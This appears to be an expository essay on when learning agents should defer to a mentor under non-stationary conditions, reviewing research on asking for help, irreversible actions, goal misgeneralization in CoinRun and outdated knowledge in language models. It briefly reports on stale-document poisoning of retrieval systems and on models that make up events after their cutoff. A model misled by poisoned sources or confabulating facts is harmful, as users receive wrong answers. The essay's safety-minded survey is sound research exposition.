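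Consulting an expert usually costs something. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consults an expert only if the expert's expected squared error plus a fee is lower than the expected squared error of the system's own forecast. In the tests, the experts were other forecasting models. On one data set, the system consulted in every round when the fee was 0 and in no rounds when it was raised to 6.4. On another, with a fee of 0.22, it consulted in 8 of 472 rounds, and its total cost was about 1 percent lower than that of the best of eight alternatives.

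The method also learns how the experts' forecasts are correlated. If two forecasts have a correlation of 0.9, hearing one removes 81 percent of the variance in the system's estimate of the other, so paying a second fee adds little information. After the initial fit, the system updates its estimate of current conditions but not the underlying model. It therefore works better when conditions resemble some period in the archive than when the climate has become unlike any period recorded there.

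### Asking instead of trying

Most learning algorithms find out whether an action is bad by taking it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study decisions where this is unacceptable because a mistake may be impossible to undo. Their agent never sees how risky an action was. It can only ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current situation.

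The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. If each of 1,000 decisions is 99.9 percent safe, the average payoff is 0.999, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only 37 percent. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Total regret must shrink towards zero, not just the average per round.

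To learn anything about situations it has not asked about, the agent needs advice to carry over between similar ones. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for any two situations x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The number L measures how quickly advice loses its value as conditions move away from those the mentor judged. If the mentor approved a crop for a 30°C summer, planting it in a 30.5°C summer adds at most 0.5L to the risk.

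The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. In each round, it

1. asks the mentor with a fixed probability, whatever the situation, and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently;
2. otherwise picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action it proposes;
3. finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action;
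4. asks again if that situation is too far away, and takes the proposed action if not.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this problem has no general solution. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that asks for help at a rate that shrinks to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent asks about only a few sections and must guess in the rest.

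However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. For one measure of simplicity, this also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small region.

### When actions cannot be reversed

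In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add ordinary rewards and let each action affect which situations come next. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

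Some earlier guarantees compare the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as doing perfectly well. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same situation and follows its own path. It separates the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor from the loss from acting worse within them. An agent that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe can't lose much from either. Under conditions similar to those of the 2024 theorem, the average reward lost per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both shrink to zero.

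The guarantees weaken quickly as n, the number of features that describe a situation, increases. In the 2024 version, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)). In the 2025 version, that share falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table applies these rates, which leave out constants and logarithms, to a million rounds.

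| Features | Regret (2024) | Rounds with a question (2024) | Rounds with a question (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 53% |

The rates come from the number of answers needed to cover an n-dimensional space. With a single feature, they work out to 17 questions over 30 harvests for the 2024 algorithm and 13 for the 2025 one. The 2025 paper says its algorithm is not ready for practical use. It suggests that starting with past data could reduce the number of questions considerably, though under drift those data would be out of date.

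### Whether the questions stop under steady drift

In both papers, the limit on the number of questions grows with the greatest distance between any two situations the agent has met. If situations stay within a fixed range, the agent eventually has an answer close to each of them, but steady drift keeps extending the range. Suppose the only feature is temperature, which rises by 0.05 degrees a year without noise, and the agent asks for help whenever the temperature is more than 0.5 degrees from any at which it already has an answer. It will ask about once a decade for as long as the warming lasts.

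The theorems also require a stricter test of familiarity for longer runs. For a million rounds and one feature, the 2024 algorithm asks for help at any distance above 0.0001, so a drift larger than that in every round would trigger a question every time. The guarantee that questions become rare therefore fails if inputs keep moving away from those seen before. Asking still makes sense because the situations are new, and questions can become less frequent once the drift stops.

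A change in the relationship between inputs and right answers is more dangerous because the inputs still look familiar. Both papers assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so an old answer stays correct. If the right answer does change, the distance test does not flag the old one, and the agent can learn the new one only from the questions it asks at random. An agent that asks at random in a tenth of rounds will get the new answer after about ten rounds on average.

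Learning from it takes longer, because the weights count all past answers equally. If 20 random questions favoured the old policy over the new one before the change, about 20 must favour the new one afterwards to offset them, which takes about 200 rounds. Discounting old answers would speed this up, but the theorems do not cover discounting.

A designer can make the agent ask for help more often by changing what it observes. The 2025 theorem assumes that the outcome probabilities for each action in each situation never change. A warming climate violates this assumption if the agent sees only this season's weather. Adding the average temperature of the past decade as a feature can turn some of the relationship change into an input shift, and the agent will treat the warmer decade as unfamiliar. Adding the calendar year works even when nobody knows what is drifting, because every answer eventually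 becomes too old to rely on. With either feature, the agent keeps asking, and each of the rates in the table gets worse.

Even perfect agreement with the mentor doesn't guarantee safety. In the 2024 model, payoffs can change over time while the mentor's policy stays the same. If that policy becomes dangerous, an agent that copies it has no regret but is as likely as the mentor to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial when the mentor is bound to fail, and recommend using such agents only where a mentor is almost always safe.

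### A mentor in a video game

The theorems assume that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained agent could do this in CoinRun, a game in which the player scores 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. A second agent, trained on the changed game, served as the mentor and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help. Each test covered 1,000 versions of the game.

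Five methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure what to do next, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the original game, so an agent with a threshold at the 20th percentile would have asked for help in 20 percent of time steps there. In the changed game it also asked in about 20 percent, which suggests that moving the coin hardly affected how sure the agent was.

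With all five methods, the agent scored better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after it had already made the mistake, when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. It did slightly better than the first five methods when it received the screen image, and clearly better with the agent's internal representation of the scene. Asking for help at random did about as well as the anomaly detector, and significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

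Trinh and colleagues also trained two rules for asking on the changed game itself, which would rarely be possible in practice, to see how much better the timing could be. Both outscored every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. With the rule based on the screen image, the agent asked for help in 11.4 percent of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1 percent) than when it was absent (13.4 percent), and tended to ask near ledges. They conclude that the agent had never learned to represent the coin, since running right was enough to score in training.

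A crop model could have the same blind spot. If extreme heat hardly affected yields in its training data, the model may have learned to ignore heat, and an uncertainty measure built on that model won't rise in a hot summer. Asking for help at random doesn't depend on which inputs the model has learned to use. The experiment also favoured deference, because the mentor had trained on the changed game and was fully up to date.

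### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by comparing models of how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many such models and updates them as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best.

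Suppose the agent gives the old climate a 70 percent probability, a hotter one 27 percent and an extreme one 3 percent. If its plan must cover 95 percent of the probability, it plans for the first two. In the earlier choice between a long-season and a short-season crop, it then plants the short-season one, which yields more in the hotter climate. If its plan must cover 99 percent, it also plans for the extreme climate. Unlike an agent that follows the plain worst-case rule, it ignores a danger once that danger's probability is small enough.

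This agent avoids experiments, so it needs a mentor to learn from. In each round, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

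One proof shows that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Experience can't refute this model before the event occurs. If the agent keeps the model among those it plans for, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

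The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − b) / w,

where b is the share of belief that the agent plans for and w is the initial probability of the disaster model. If w is 0.01, a share of 95 percent gives a limit of 5, which guarantees nothing, while a share of 99.99 percent gives a limit of 1 percent.

These results can still hold under steady drift, because a world-model may depend on the entire history. If the true course of the warming is among the models the agent considers, the agent can learn the trend and stop asking for help, whereas an agent that relies on distance keeps encountering unfamiliar situations. If the true course is missing, the guarantees do not apply. They also cover only events that have never happened, which would exclude a crop failure that occurred once in 1976. Cohen and Hutter give no limits on how long the learning takes, and computing their agent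 is practical only for very simple sets of models.

### Language models with outdated facts

A language model learns from text written up to a cutoff date. If a country later elects a new president, the question "Who is the president?" stays the same but the right answer changes, which is a relationship change. The model has to detect that its answer may be out of date in order to look the fact up or abstain.

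*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 3,511 samples for each of six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. It separates correct answers about stable facts from recalled facts that are out of date and from invented answers (confabulation). Llama-2, which has the earliest cutoff, gave the most outdated and invented answers, partly because an earlier cutoff leaves more later years to ask about. All six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

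A model could compare the date of a question with its training cutoff, but it may not be able to identify that cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models can give a cutoff that is too early and also make up events from long after their training. Several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. The paper also warns that models with a search tool may not detect that a question depends on the date. For instance, a request for medical advice may not mention a date even though the recommended treatment has recently changed.

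Looking up a fact can also make an answer worse. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns cases where an outdated document overrides a model's correct answer. A system that searches therefore has to check how old its sources are, as well as how old its own knowledge is.

### A mentor who learned from the same past

The main objection to deference is that the mentor's knowledge may be as outdated as the system's. In France in 2016, for example, experts made the same error as the crop models. Suppose a system estimates next year's temperature from a thirty-year average. A mentor who relies on the same thirty years makes the same error, so any fee for asking is wasted. The mentor's agreement is also no evidence that the estimate is right, since both estimates are too cold for the same reason. In the earlier example, a mentor who relies on the latest nine years would lower the squared error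 by 0.46, so by the rule of Montreuil and colleagues, asking is worth a fee of up to 0.46.

A system therefore has good reason to defer to a mentor with newer data. It also has good reason to defer to one with a different kind of evidence, such as the soil-moisture estimates behind the federal centre's lower forecast in California in 2021. An agronomist walking through a field can see diseased plants even if no earlier season looked like this one. The mentor needs a source of information that the drift has not made obsolete, but doesn't need a longer memory than the system.

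A mentor may also have the authority to accept a loss. How much risk a farmer should take depends on their savings and debts, and a system has no authority to make that choice for them. Authority is also needed to correct a failure. Malawi's drought policy had no procedure for overriding its trigger, so noticing the mistake was not enough to fix it.

With one harvest a year, a system would need many years to judge a mentor by their recent record. Asking what the mentor's advice is based on, and how old that information is, is quicker. If the advice is based on the same historical data the system uses, the system should look for someone else or choose an action that does acceptably in both the old climate and the new one.

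### Delay and attention

An agent that asks for help still needs a plan for the time before the answer arrives. A farmer can sometimes postpone sowing for a few days, but the operator of a filling reservoir can't pause the inflow. The agent's interim action needs the same scrutiny as a baseline policy. Chow's calculation should include the loss from delay in the penalty for declining, which makes declining less attractive when a decision is urgent.

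Questions also take up the mentor's time. If an agent asks for help in 100,000 of a million rounds and each answer takes a minute, the mentor spends about 1,700 hours answering, which is most of a working year. A tired mentor may give worse answers, as the radiologists' late-morning results suggest, so unnecessary questions can worsen the answers to necessary ones. Trinh and colleagues left the burden of providing help out of their agent's score because it varies so much between applications.

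Under steady drift, demand for help is uneven. If 500 farms in a district use similar systems, a record-hot summer is unfamiliar to all of them at once, and they may all ask the same few agronomists in the same week. An advisory service staffed for an average year will be overwhelmed in the years when farms most need its advice.
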